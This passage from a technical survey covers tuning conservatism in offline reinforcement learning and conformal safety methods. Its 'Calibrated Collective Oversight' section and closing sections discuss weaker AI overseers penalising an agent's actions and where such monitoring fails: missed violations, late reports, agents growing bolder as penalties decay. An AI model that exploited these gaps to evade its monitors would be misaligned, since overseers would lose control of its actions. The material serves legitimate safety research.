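Even when the data carry the true reward, designers often find the calculated margin too wide to be useful and multiply it by a tuned factor below 1. Suppose a designer multiplies the margin of 0.22 for 1,000 actions by 0.3. With the new margin of 0.067, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 410 on the failure probability, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The true failure rate might still be low, but the designer would have to measure it.

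The right multiplier can also be hard to find. Laroche and colleagues tested a method that lowers the reward for rarely recorded actions. On their grid, it worked very well on average with a multiplier of 0.003. At 0.002 or below, the agent behaved as if there were no penalty, and at 0.004 or above, it stayed where data were plentiful and ignored the goal. Even at 0.003, it sometimes did worse than the base policy when data were scarce.

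Even without tuning, δ limits the probability that the data are misleading enough to break the bounds, not the probability that a particular action causes harm. If a company trains one policy and installs it on 10,000 robots, δ = 0.05 means there is at most a 5% chance that the guarantee fails for the shared policy, not that about 500 robots will fail. If the guarantee does fail, all 10,000 robots could have the same fault.

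### The case for keeping the bounds

Defenders of pessimism can reply that the formulas are useful even if their constants are too large. The formulas make the agent more cautious about actions with few records and less cautious as it gets more data, so the designer has to tune only one multiplier for all the margins. This approach has worked well with baseline bootstrapping, where thresholds far below the theoretical ones gave safe policies in most tests. In a simulated helicopter task with neural networks, policies trained with thresholds of 8 or more outperformed the base policy even when averaged over the worst 10% of runs.

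Jin and colleagues also prove that, in linear environments, no method using the same data can improve on the worst-case guarantee of pessimistic value iteration by more than a factor that depends on the numbers of features and steps. That factor could be large in a task with many of both. Xie and colleagues say their method automatically finds the best balance between relying on well-covered behaviour and extrapolating beyond it, which many earlier methods required the designer to set. They also prove that the new policy can be only slightly worse than the base policy that produced the data, provided that the base policy is among the candidate policies, there are enough data, and the candidate value functions fit well.

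These replies are strongest when the main danger is a shortage of data. A designer who suspects that the proxy itself is wrong could subtract a second margin for its errors that doesn't shrink as records accumulate. On the grid with 20,000 records, subtracting a further 0.05 from the corrupt tile alone would send the agent back to the goal tiles, but the designer would have to know which tile to distrust, because subtracting 0.05 from every tile wouldn't change the agent's choice.

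## Tuning conservatism on logged data, without trial runs

When a calculated margin is too wide to use, designers usually run the agent at several settings and compare the results. That may be unacceptable for a system that doses patients or drives a car. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and doesn't act until training ends. The policy that produced the log serves as the base policy. Ideally, the designer would also use the log to choose the conservatism coefficient.

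### Errors that nothing corrects

Most offline methods train a *critic*, a network that estimates *Q*(*s*,*a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the agent's policy π. For each logged step, the critic learns to match a target:

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

The log records the reward *r* and the next state *s*′, but the agent chooses the next action, π(*s*′), and the log may contain no example of it.

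Suppose a warehouse robot's log shows only left turns at a certain junction. A left turn is worth 10 and a right turn is worth 2, but the critic values the right turn at 14. A robot learning by trial and error would turn right, see the result and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't test the turn, so it keeps the estimate of 14, and its training targets spread the error to every state that leads to the junction. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that a policy trained to maximize such estimates tends to move towards untried actions with erroneously high values.

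They compared several algorithms on D4RL, a collection of logs mostly from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. One log came from an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Imitating that log scored 107.0, while an algorithm designed for learning by trial and error, with no added conservatism, scored −1.9.

### Three coefficients

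Kumar and colleagues' own algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the critic's values for actions that the agent favours and raises them for actions in the log. The critic minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

where *D* is the log and α is the conservatism coefficient. If the critic can represent any set of values, the solution for each action is

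$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\,(\rho(a)-1)$$

where ρ is the density ratio between the agent's policy and the base policy. An action that the agent takes five times as often as the base policy loses 4α, and one that it takes half as often gains α/2. The average subtraction over the agent's actions is α times the chi-squared divergence, so CQL amounts to a chi-squared penalty in each state.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the critic doesn't overestimate the policy's value if α is large enough. Other things being equal, the required α is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records of the least-visited state. It also depends on constants that the designer doesn't know. For Atari games, they used α = 1 with a tenth of the available data and α = 4 with a hundredth. The square-root rule would have raised α from 1 to 3.2.

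A simpler algorithm, TD3+BC, adds an imitation penalty (BC stands for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation). Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\text{average }|Q|}-b\,(\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

A larger *b* makes the policy more conservative. Fujimoto and Gu put their coefficient, α = 1/*b*, on the value term, so it works in the opposite direction. Dividing by the average size of *Q*, like dividing by the denominator in AUP, cancels the scale of the rewards but not a constant added to them.

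Fujimoto and Gu used *b* = 0.4 for all 15 of their logs. Performance was effectively the same at *b* = 0.33 and *b* = 0.5. On some tasks it began to fall at 0.25, where the agent imitates less, and at 1, where it imitates more. This is encouraging for a designer who wants a default value, but they could check how well each value worked only by running the policies in a simulator.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent inside a learned model of the environment and lower its reward where the model is uncertain:

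$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-w\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the uncertainty and *w* is the conservatism coefficient. (The paper's symbol for *w* is λ, but it is unrelated to the impact weight.) Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and *u* is an upper limit on the model's error in total variation distance. The theory then gives *w* = γ/(1 − γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99. The resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2*w* times the total uncertainty that the other policy would encounter. If that uncertainty is 0.001 at every step, the total is 0.1 and the shortfall is at most 19.8, out of a maximum total reward of 100. If it is 0.01 at every step, the bound is 198, which exceeds the maximum total reward and so guarantees nothing.

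Yu and colleagues had no such upper limit for their neural networks. They replaced *u* with the largest standard deviation that any of several networks predicted, and chose *w* freely. For most logs they tried *w* = 1 and *w* = 5, each with two lengths of simulated practice, and reported the best final performance. A designer who has only a log can't repeat that search. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO for real robots, still treats the coefficient as a hyperparameter that the designer has to set.

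The penalty also matters much more on some tasks than on others. On one HalfCheetah log, the agent's average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. When the agent had to use a log of running to learn to jump, its average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it. A designer who tested only the first task might wrongly conclude that the penalty was unnecessary.

### Estimating a policy's value from the log

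*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure in which the designer trains policies at several settings, scores each one from the log, and runs only the top few in the real environment. The hard part is finding a score that predicts how the policies will perform.

*Importance weighting* reuses the logged rewards but gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would make more likely. If episode *i* earned a total reward of *G*ᵢ, the estimate from *n* episodes is

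$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\prod_{t}\rho(a_{i,t})$$

The reweighted estimate is correct on average if the designer knows the base policy's probabilities and the base policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. But because the density ratios multiply across steps, a few episodes can dominate the sum. If the policies' chi-squared divergence is 0.25 at every step, 10,000 logged episodes of 20 steps are only as informative as about 115 episodes from the new policy itself. With 100 steps, the designer would need billions of logged episodes to match one from the new policy.

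Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but can understate harm. If the new policy makes a harmful sequence 50 times as likely and the designer caps weights at 10, the estimate includes only a fifth of the harm from that sequence. Actions that never appear in the log contribute nothing to the estimate, however often the new policy takes them. Paine and colleagues point out that importance weighting is hard to apply when actions are continuous, as in most robotics.

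*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) avoids density ratios by training a new critic for each finished policy. It uses the same kind of target as before, but the policy is fixed and can't shift towards the new critic's errors. But the target still requires a value for the action π(*s*′), and if the log contains no such action, the network has to extrapolate from other actions. In the junction example, FQE could repeat the original mistake and value a right turn at 14.

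### How well the rankings work

Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, including moving blocks with a robotic arm and steering a humanoid through a corridor using camera images. For each task, they trained 64 policies to imitate the log, 128 with critic-regularized regression (CRR), which imitates the log but favours actions with high estimated value, and 64 with D4PG, which maximizes the critic's value estimate without keeping the policy close to the log. They ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value.

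The critics from the original training overestimated values on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but produced the worst. Re-evaluation with FQE greatly reduced the overestimates, although D4PG's values on the humanoid tasks remained much too high.

Ranking imitation and CRR policies by FQE's estimated value at the start of an episode gave a rank correlation above 0.9 with their true order on most tasks (1 is a perfect ranking). The best of the five top-ranked policies was often almost as good as the best policy overall. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was quite low for D4PG policies, and ranking policies from all three algorithms together was also unreliable.

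FQE therefore worked best for policies that already stayed close to the log. If the candidates include very loose settings, FQE may wrongly rank one of them highest. Excluding them makes the ranking more reliable, but the designer then has to decide which settings are too loose, which is much of what the ranking was supposed to determine. The experiment also tested only two values of CRR's own coefficient, 0.1 and 10, so it doesn't show that FQE can correctly rank similar levels of conservatism.

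*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on healthcare, cites a benchmark on continuous control tasks in which FQE was also the most effective evaluation method.

### Reading the training curves

A designer can also watch the critic's estimates during training. Kumar and colleagues used these estimates in a version of CQL that adjusts α automatically. α rises when the critic's values for the agent's actions exceed its values for logged actions by more than a threshold τ on average, and falls otherwise. The designer has to choose τ, and a smaller τ is more conservative.

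With τ = 2, α sometimes reached the millions and the estimated values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, estimates on logs of human demonstrations sometimes rose above one million. On those logs, τ = 5 kept the estimates below the true values, so the researchers chose that value without running any policies. In one maze task, adjusting α automatically gave an average return of 0.53, compared with 0.21 for a fixed α of 5.

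*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns this idea into a set of measurements to track during training, with guidance on how to adjust the algorithm and network in response. The workflow produced effective policies without trial runs in several simulated settings and on three tasks with two real robots.

Large errors are easier to spot on a curve than moderate ones. If rewards can't exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, an estimated value of one million must be wrong, since the maximum is 100. But an estimate of 60 for a policy whose true value is 40 looks reasonable. The critic's training error is a poor guide because it measures how well the critic fits logged actions. Paine and colleagues found that ranking policies by this error was clearly less effective than ranking them by estimated value.

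A high estimated value can indicate a good policy or a bad one, depending on how the critic errs. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trained policies that decide how long to hold buses at stops, using many different settings. The critics were too pessimistic, but their average value estimates at the end of training clearly separated the good policies from the bad ones. On Paine and colleagues' humanoid tasks, where the critics were too optimistic, choosing the highest estimate would have favoured the worst algorithm.

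### Testing in a learned simulator

A designer without a simulator can learn one from part of the log and run every candidate policy in it. Keeping that part out of the training data prevents a policy from simply exploiting errors in the model it trained on. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses such a simulator, which predicts what will happen next from the most similar logged situations. The paper chooses settings for agents that will keep learning after deployment, so the simulator has to predict how an agent will learn as well as how it will act.

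Designers can check the simulator's predictions on held-out steps, but those steps also come from the base policy. If that policy only ever turned left, the check can't show whether the simulator predicts right turns correctly. Even a low error rate also adds up over many steps. A simulator with a 1% chance of a serious error at each step has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) uses MOPO to show the limits of choosing between learned models by their held-out error or by an estimate of the resulting policy's value.

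### What the evaluator has to assume

In the junction example, the robot's log would look the same whether a right turn was worth 14 or 2. An evaluator that ranks turning right first is correct in the first case and wrong in the second, and no calculation on the log can determine which case holds. The ranking must come from an assumption about untried actions, such as how a neural network extrapolates or which situations a simulator treats as similar. A worst-case evaluator also needs its own pessimism level.

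Tuning an agent on logged data therefore also requires choosing an evaluator and its settings. Paine and colleagues used default settings for FQE and described how to choose them as an open problem. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) aims to remove such settings, but researchers are still working on how to choose an evaluator, as in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

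*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies can't require much less data than estimating a policy's value. If a method always picked the better policy, a designer could use it to estimate a new policy's value by comparing that policy with alternatives of known value. If the new policy beat one worth 5, for example, the designer could compare it next with one worth 7.5, and each comparison would narrow the range.

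Moving the problem can still make it easier, because an evaluator only needs to put the policies in roughly the right order. Paine and colleagues also found that FQE was not very sensitive to how long they trained it. The log also contains evidence about actions that the base policy took occasionally.

None of these methods corrects a faulty proxy, because they all predict the reward recorded in the log. If the log also contains a more trustworthy outcome than the one used for training, a designer can evaluate the agent on that outcome instead. For example, a hospital could train an agent on daily symptom scores and use FQE to estimate survival.

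### A guarantee for a range of coefficients

Choosing the coefficient would be less risky if every plausible value produced a policy at least as good as the base policy. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works towards this with *relative pessimism*, in which the agent maximizes its worst-case improvement over the base policy instead of its worst-case total reward.

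For a policy π and a possible value function *f*, define the apparent improvement over the logged actions as

$$L_\pi(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[f(s,\pi(s))-f(s,a)\big]$$

For each policy π, an adversarial critic chooses the *f* that minimizes *L*_π(*f*) + η Err_π(*f*), where Err_π(*f*) measures how badly *f* fits the logged rewards and transitions. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest *L*_π(*f*) under the *f* chosen for that policy. A larger η forces the critic to fit the data more closely, which makes the agent *less* conservative. At η = 0, the critic can usually make any departure from the log look harmful, so the agent imitates the logged behavior.

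With unlimited data, the agent does at least as well as the base policy for every η. The critic minimizes the sum of *L*_π and an error penalty that is never negative. The true value function of π fits the data perfectly, so its penalty is zero, and the critic's *L*_π can't exceed that function's *L*_π. That value is the policy's true improvement over the base policy, multiplied by 1 − γ. The base policy has an *L* of zero under every *f*, so the policy with the highest *L* scores at least zero, and its true improvement can't be negative.

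The argument requires the base policy and the true value functions to be among the candidates. With limited data, the true value function also appears to have an error ε, which can reduce the policy's total reward by up to ηε/(1 − γ), in addition to losses from other sampling errors. If ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, this loss can reach 0.01 at η = 1 and 10 at η = 1,000. So the guarantee holds for a wide range of η, but not for every value. Within that range, a policy trained with a poorly chosen η can't earn much less recorded reward than the base policy, but the designer still has to choose η well to get a large improvement.

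Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a conservative critic on sequences of several logged steps instead of single steps, which keeps its estimates closer to the base policy's values. They claim that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the base policy and that the method avoids some of the excessive pessimism of earlier ones.

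### Choosing the level after training

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a single policy that takes the conservatism coefficient as an extra input. The user can start with imitation and gradually make the policy less conservative while watching the results, without retraining.

The user may notice problems that the proxy leaves out, which log-based scores cannot detect. But each new setting is a trial run in the real environment, and the policy may fail suddenly as the user makes it less conservative. The method is therefore best suited to tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible.

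### A small number of trial runs

Published comparisons of offline methods often assume that researchers can test many settings and report the best. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) argues that comparisons should account for how many policies a designer can test. It finds that imitation is often the better choice when this number is small, and that the best method for selecting policies to test also depends on this number.

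Suppose imitation scores 60 at every setting, while an offline learning algorithm scores 90 at a fifth of its settings and 30 at the rest. The designer tests randomly chosen settings and keeps the best policy.

| Policies tested | Expected score, offline learning | Score, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 60 |
| 2 | 52 | 60 |
| 3 | 59 | 60 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 |
| 10 | 84 | 60 |

The designer should choose imitation unless they can test at least four policies. But with four tests, they would run about three bad policies on average, which may be too many if a bad policy can injure someone. A reliable ranking of the policies from the log would reduce that number.

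Short tests can also mislead. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline-trained policies varied greatly from one episode to the next, even when their average was reasonable. Performance also changed a lot between evaluations late in training, so two policies trained with the same coefficient could differ because training stopped at different moments.

Recent work tries to learn more from each trial. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each test based on earlier results, to select a learned model with little real interaction. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a varied pool of policies on logged data and predicts how well each will perform after further training in the real environment.

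These methods relax the requirement that the agent learn everything from the log. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's emphasis on conservatism to that requirement, since a policy that never changes after deployment can't correct its mistakes. An agent that keeps learning could start with a less conservative setting, provided its early mistakes are small enough to tolerate.

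## Calibrating to a stated rate of violations

Designers usually know better how often an agent may do something unacceptable than what its conservatism parameter should be. *Conformal* methods let them state the tolerated rate of violations, α, and calculate the parameter from it. These methods compare a new case with past cases of the same kind, and their guarantees hold even if the agent's model is wrong. The designer also has to define a *loss* for each decision, typically 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

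### From a tolerated rate to a setting

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, describe a simple version for designers who have test cases and a simulator. The designer tries every setting on all *n* cases and picks the least conservative one that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{number of violations}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 cases and α = 10%, the agent may cause at most nine violations. The added 1 stands for the next case, which the designer counts as a violation because its outcome is unknown.

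To see why this works, suppose a designer knew the next outcome and chose the setting using all 100 cases. At most ten of them would be violations, and the next case would be no more likely than any other to be one of those. A designer who doesn't know the outcome may choose a more cautious setting, but the guarantee still holds as long as extra caution never causes extra violations.

Designers who have already chosen a pessimism level for other reasons can run the calculation in reverse to estimate the rate of violations to expect. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) does this for a worst-case planner, calculating an upper estimate of its expected loss at the chosen level. With the adjustment above, a setting that caused four violations in 99 cases would have an estimated rate of 5%.

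### When more caution causes more violations

Extra caution sometimes causes violations. Suppose a medical assistant drafts an answer with four claims and deletes those below a confidence threshold. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If the claim with the highest confidence is false and the other three are true, a low threshold keeps all four and the loss is 25%. Raising the threshold until only the false claim remains increases the loss to 100%.

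The ordinary method can then pick a setting where the measured loss happens to fall below α, even though the loss exceeds α at slightly more cautious settings. Prinster and colleagues instead start from the most cautious setting and move towards bolder ones, stopping before the first that fails, so every setting more cautious than the chosen one has also passed.

The method was tested on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, after another model had split the answers into separate claims. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target for every α tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

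### Conformal policy control

In the medical test, a designer could apply any threshold to answers already recorded. But a new policy takes different actions from the old one, and running it to count its violations may be too dangerous. Prinster and colleagues estimate the number of violations from a log of the old policy's behaviour, using a method they call *conformal policy control*.

The designer needs a safe policy π₀ whose violation rate is already below α, a log of its actions with their losses, and an optimized policy π₁ that may be unsafe. The method limits how far the optimized policy can raise the probability of any action:

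$$\pi_c(a)=\frac{\min\big(\pi_1(a),\;c\,\pi_0(a)\big)}{\psi(c)}$$

ψ(*c*) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When *c* is very small, the result is the safe policy, and when *c* is very large, it is the optimized one. (Prinster and colleagues write β for *c*, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

For each value of *c*, from the smallest up, the method applies importance weighting to the log, with a weight of *w*ᵢ = π_*c*(*a*ᵢ)/π₀(*a*ᵢ) for each action. The estimated loss is

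$$\hat R(c)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}$$

where *B* is the largest possible loss and *w*ₘₐₓ is the largest weight that the next action could have. As before, the calculation assumes the worst about the next action. The search stops when the estimate exceeds α and keeps the last value of *c* that passed.

In the grid from the earlier examples, suppose the base policy is the safe policy and visiting the corrupt tile is a violation. An optimized policy goes to the corrupt tile 50% of the time, to a goal tile 40% and to an empty tile 10%. With α = 10% and unlimited records, the method sets *c* to 5.6. The resulting policy goes to the corrupt tile 10% of the time, to a goal tile 72% and to an empty tile 18%. It earns an average true reward of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the safe policy.

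To act, the system draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability *c*π₀(*a*)/π₁(*a*), or always if that ratio is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it accepts every draw of a goal or empty tile but only 11% of its draws of the corrupt tile. The acceptance rule uses only the two policies' probabilities, so the system doesn't have to recognize the corrupt tile as dangerous. When *c* is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of its actions takes fewer draws.

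The method therefore computes a density-ratio cap. After rescaling, the new policy makes no action more than *c*/ψ(*c*) times as likely as the safe policy did, a factor of 10 in this example. A designer who knew that the safe policy visits the corrupt tile 1% of the time would get the same cap from the earlier rule by dividing the tolerated 10% by 1%. Conformal policy control estimates the cap from the log, without knowing that rate in advance.

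With fewer records, the assumption about the next action matters more and the policy becomes more cautious. The new policy goes to the corrupt tile 9.2% of the time if a log of 1,000 actions contains ten visits to it, but only 5.3% of the time if a log of 100 actions contains one.

### What the guarantee covers

An obvious alternative is to estimate the violation rate of every candidate policy from the log and deploy the boldest one that appears safe. But this favours candidates whose estimates are too low by luck. The guarantee for conformal policy control takes this selection into account:

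$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

ε is the average relative change in the chosen *c* when one record replaces another. With α = 0.1, *B* = 1 and an average change of 2%, the bound is 0.118. Designers don't know ε beforehand, but they could get a rough idea of it by repeating the search with individual records left out.

The proof relies on the policy changing smoothly with the cap *c*, and doesn't assume that a smaller cap always means fewer violations. Doubling *c* can at most double or halve the probability of any action. This is true for any pair of policies, so the designer doesn't need to assume anything about how losses vary in the environment.

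The guarantee is an average over possible logs, so an unlucky log can produce a policy whose violation rate exceeds α. In the example, about 7% of logs with 1,000 actions would contain five or fewer visits to the corrupt tile. Given a log with five visits, the method would choose a policy that goes there about 16% of the time. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a medical assistant with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong far more often about one rare disease. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the designer may have to calibrate again.

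When the log comes from several successive policies, the exact weights take too long to compute. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past actions as draws from one mixture of those policies, and they estimate *w*ₘₐₓ from a sample. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation is experimental.

One experiment used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. A learner chose which records to add to its training data, and choosing a record outside a permitted region counted as a violation. At α = 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than it was without any restriction.

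In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens in an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method controlled the infeasible share at the targets tested. With α above 0.6, the model also found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

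These results are encouraging, but a violation in either experiment only wastes an attempt. If violations caused injuries, a 20% rate would be unacceptable, and much lower rates require much more data. To allow a density ratio of 10 at α = 0.1%, the method needs roughly 10,000 logged actions even if none of them is a violation.

### Adjusting the parameter after each outcome

A designer without a suitable log can let the agent act and correct the parameter as outcomes arrive. Lekeufack and colleagues call this approach *conformal decision theory*. If a larger λ makes the agent more conservative, the update after each step is

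$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where ℓ is the loss, between 0 and 1, and η is a step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a step without one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless steps to cancel the effect of one violation, which is how the rule aims for a rate of one in 20.

The rule's guarantee holds however situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. But some setting must be cautious enough to bring the average loss down to α or below within a fixed number of steps. The delay allows for systems that can't change course instantly, such as a moving robot.

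Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to cross an area crowded with pedestrians, whose movements were recorded from real people. λ set how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone, while a very cautious one never arrived. With η at 100, 500 or 1,000, the robot using the rule crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision.

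With η at 50, the robot did collide, because λ adapted too slowly when people came close. Its average distance from the nearest person was still 3.3 metres, well above the target. The designer had replaced one hand-set parameter with another, and had chosen a loss that the robot could keep low on average while still hitting someone.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

In *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, Overman and Bayati apply this rule to the weight λ of an impact penalty. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the agent proposes. As before, the penalty is λ times the total difference between these scores and the overseers' scores for the baseline action. The overseers only have to score harmful actions differently from the baseline, and they don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

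Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action, which must cause no loss. If the agent starts at λ₀, its average loss over *T* steps is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

Adding up all the updates shows why. The average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by η*T*. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent causes no loss and λ can only fall, so λ never exceeds λ̄ by more than one step of size η.

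The designer can run the rule without knowing λ̄, but calculating the bound requires either λ̄ or the threshold *B*/κ from the section on impact weights. Suppose λ̄ is 1 above the starting weight and η = 0.1. After 100 steps, the worst-case excess is (10 + 1)/100 = 0.11, so a target of 5% guarantees only a violation rate of at most 16%. After 1,000 steps, the worst-case excess is 0.011.

A larger η tightens the bound. At η = 1, the excess after 100 steps is only 0.02. But each violation then raises λ by 0.95, and the agent may do little useful work until λ comes down again. Starting with λ₀ close to λ̄ also tightens the bound, but makes the agent start slowly.

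Overman and Bayati tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the options at each step. Five overseers, all running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at zero and η = 0.1.

| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Reward |
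|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

Violation rates were slightly above the 5% and 10% targets. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few at the 5% target. The bound would have allowed a much larger excess. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty and caused far fewer violations. In a separate coding experiment, violation rates were at most 0.3 percentage points above their targets and up to 4 points below.

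The requirement for a harmless baseline was unusually easy to meet in the game. A separate call to Sonnet 4.5 counted the ethical violations in every option, and the baseline action was the option with the fewest. The loss included only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline was harmless by definition. Outside a game, a designer who could count violations before the agent acted could simply forbid the options that would cause them.

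The rule can also raise the violation rate toward α. During a harmless stretch λ keeps falling, so the agent becomes bolder until it causes another violation or has no penalty left. If an agent could do its job almost as well with 1% violations, a target of 5% may still lead to about 5%. The designer should therefore set α to the lowest rate that leaves the agent useful, which may be well below the highest rate they could tolerate.

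### Harm that nobody can observe

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a decision caused harm, even afterwards. Suppose a patient does badly after treatment. The treatment harmed them only if they would have done well without it, and no one can see both outcomes. A positive average effect doesn't rule out harm either, since a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount still improves the average.

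Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit the probability that a new person both receives the treatment and is worse off for it. They use data from a randomized experiment and a model that predicts how well each person would do. In the simplest version, the system calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{treated people who did badly but looked at least as promising}}{1+\text{treated people}}$$

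where "promising" refers to the model's prediction and the comparison is with the new person. The system treats the new person only if *p* ≤ α. With 99 treated people and α = 10%, it does so if at most nine of them did badly despite looking at least as promising.

Counting every treated person who does badly overstates the harm, because some of them would have done badly anyway. The untreated group provides another upper limit, since the treatment can harm only people who would have done well without it. If 30% of treated people do badly and 60% of untreated people do well, the treatment can harm at most 30% of people. The full method divides people by their characteristics and, for each kind of person, uses whichever group the model predicts will give the lower limit.

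With data from a randomized experiment, the guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model leads the system to treat fewer people or the wrong ones. With data from ordinary practice, where doctors chose whom to treat, the guarantee is only approximate, and it requires a large sample and a good model of either the doctors' choices or the patients' outcomes.

In simulations with 500 to 2,000 people and α = 10%, the method kept harm at or below the target, while three alternatives far exceeded it. The simulations made harm as common as the observable data allowed, a hard test for methods that assume the two outcomes tend to go together.

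Here α limits the share of *all* people who are treated and harmed, which a designer could easily misread as the share of treated people who are harmed. If the system treats only 20% of people, α = 10% allows it to harm half of those it treats. Treating a random 10% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, so meeting the target doesn't show that the system is good at choosing whom to treat.

### What the designer still has to supply

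Each of these methods replaces a parameter that is hard to interpret with a rate that people can discuss, but the designer has to define the loss and make sure someone can measure it, or at least an upper limit on it. If a judge misses half of all violations, an agent that keeps the recorded rate at 5% has a true rate of 10%, and more data won't correct this. Overman and Bayati show that random errors matter less, because they average out. Late reports slow the correction. If outcomes arrive 200 steps late in the earlier example, the worst-case excess after 1,000 steps rises from 0.011 to 0.211.

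The loss also needs an upper limit. If every violation counts as 1, a rude reply and a deleted database use up the same share of α. The designer can give the rude reply a loss of 0.001 instead, but the agent may then delete a database to avoid a thousand rude replies.

These methods also need a safe fallback. Conformal policy control needs a policy that already meets the target, and Calibrated Collective Oversight needs a harmless baseline action in every situation. In Jin and Egami's method, withholding treatment is safe by definition, because harm means doing worse with treatment than without it. A patient who dies because the system withheld a useful drug therefore doesn't count as harmed.

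Finally, the designer has to accept some violations. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day at α = 1% may cause 100 violations a day. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and that designers should also monitor individual actions for them. With the same λ̄ and η as before, reducing the worst-case excess to one in a million would take 11 million steps, and λ rises only after a loss has occurred.

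## One setting for all situations, or one that varies

A designer can use the same conservatism parameter in every situation or vary it. The conformal rules above change λ over time as losses occur. Other methods set the level of caution separately for each answer, word or state, usually based on an estimate of uncertainty.

### The case for one coefficient

The usual KL objective averages reward and divergence over all prompts and multiplies the divergence by a single β. This gives the highest proxy reward possible for a given total divergence. On every prompt, the model moves away from the base policy until another nat of divergence would add only β to the reward. If another nat added more on some prompts than on others, shifting divergence towards those prompts would raise the average reward without increasing the total divergence.

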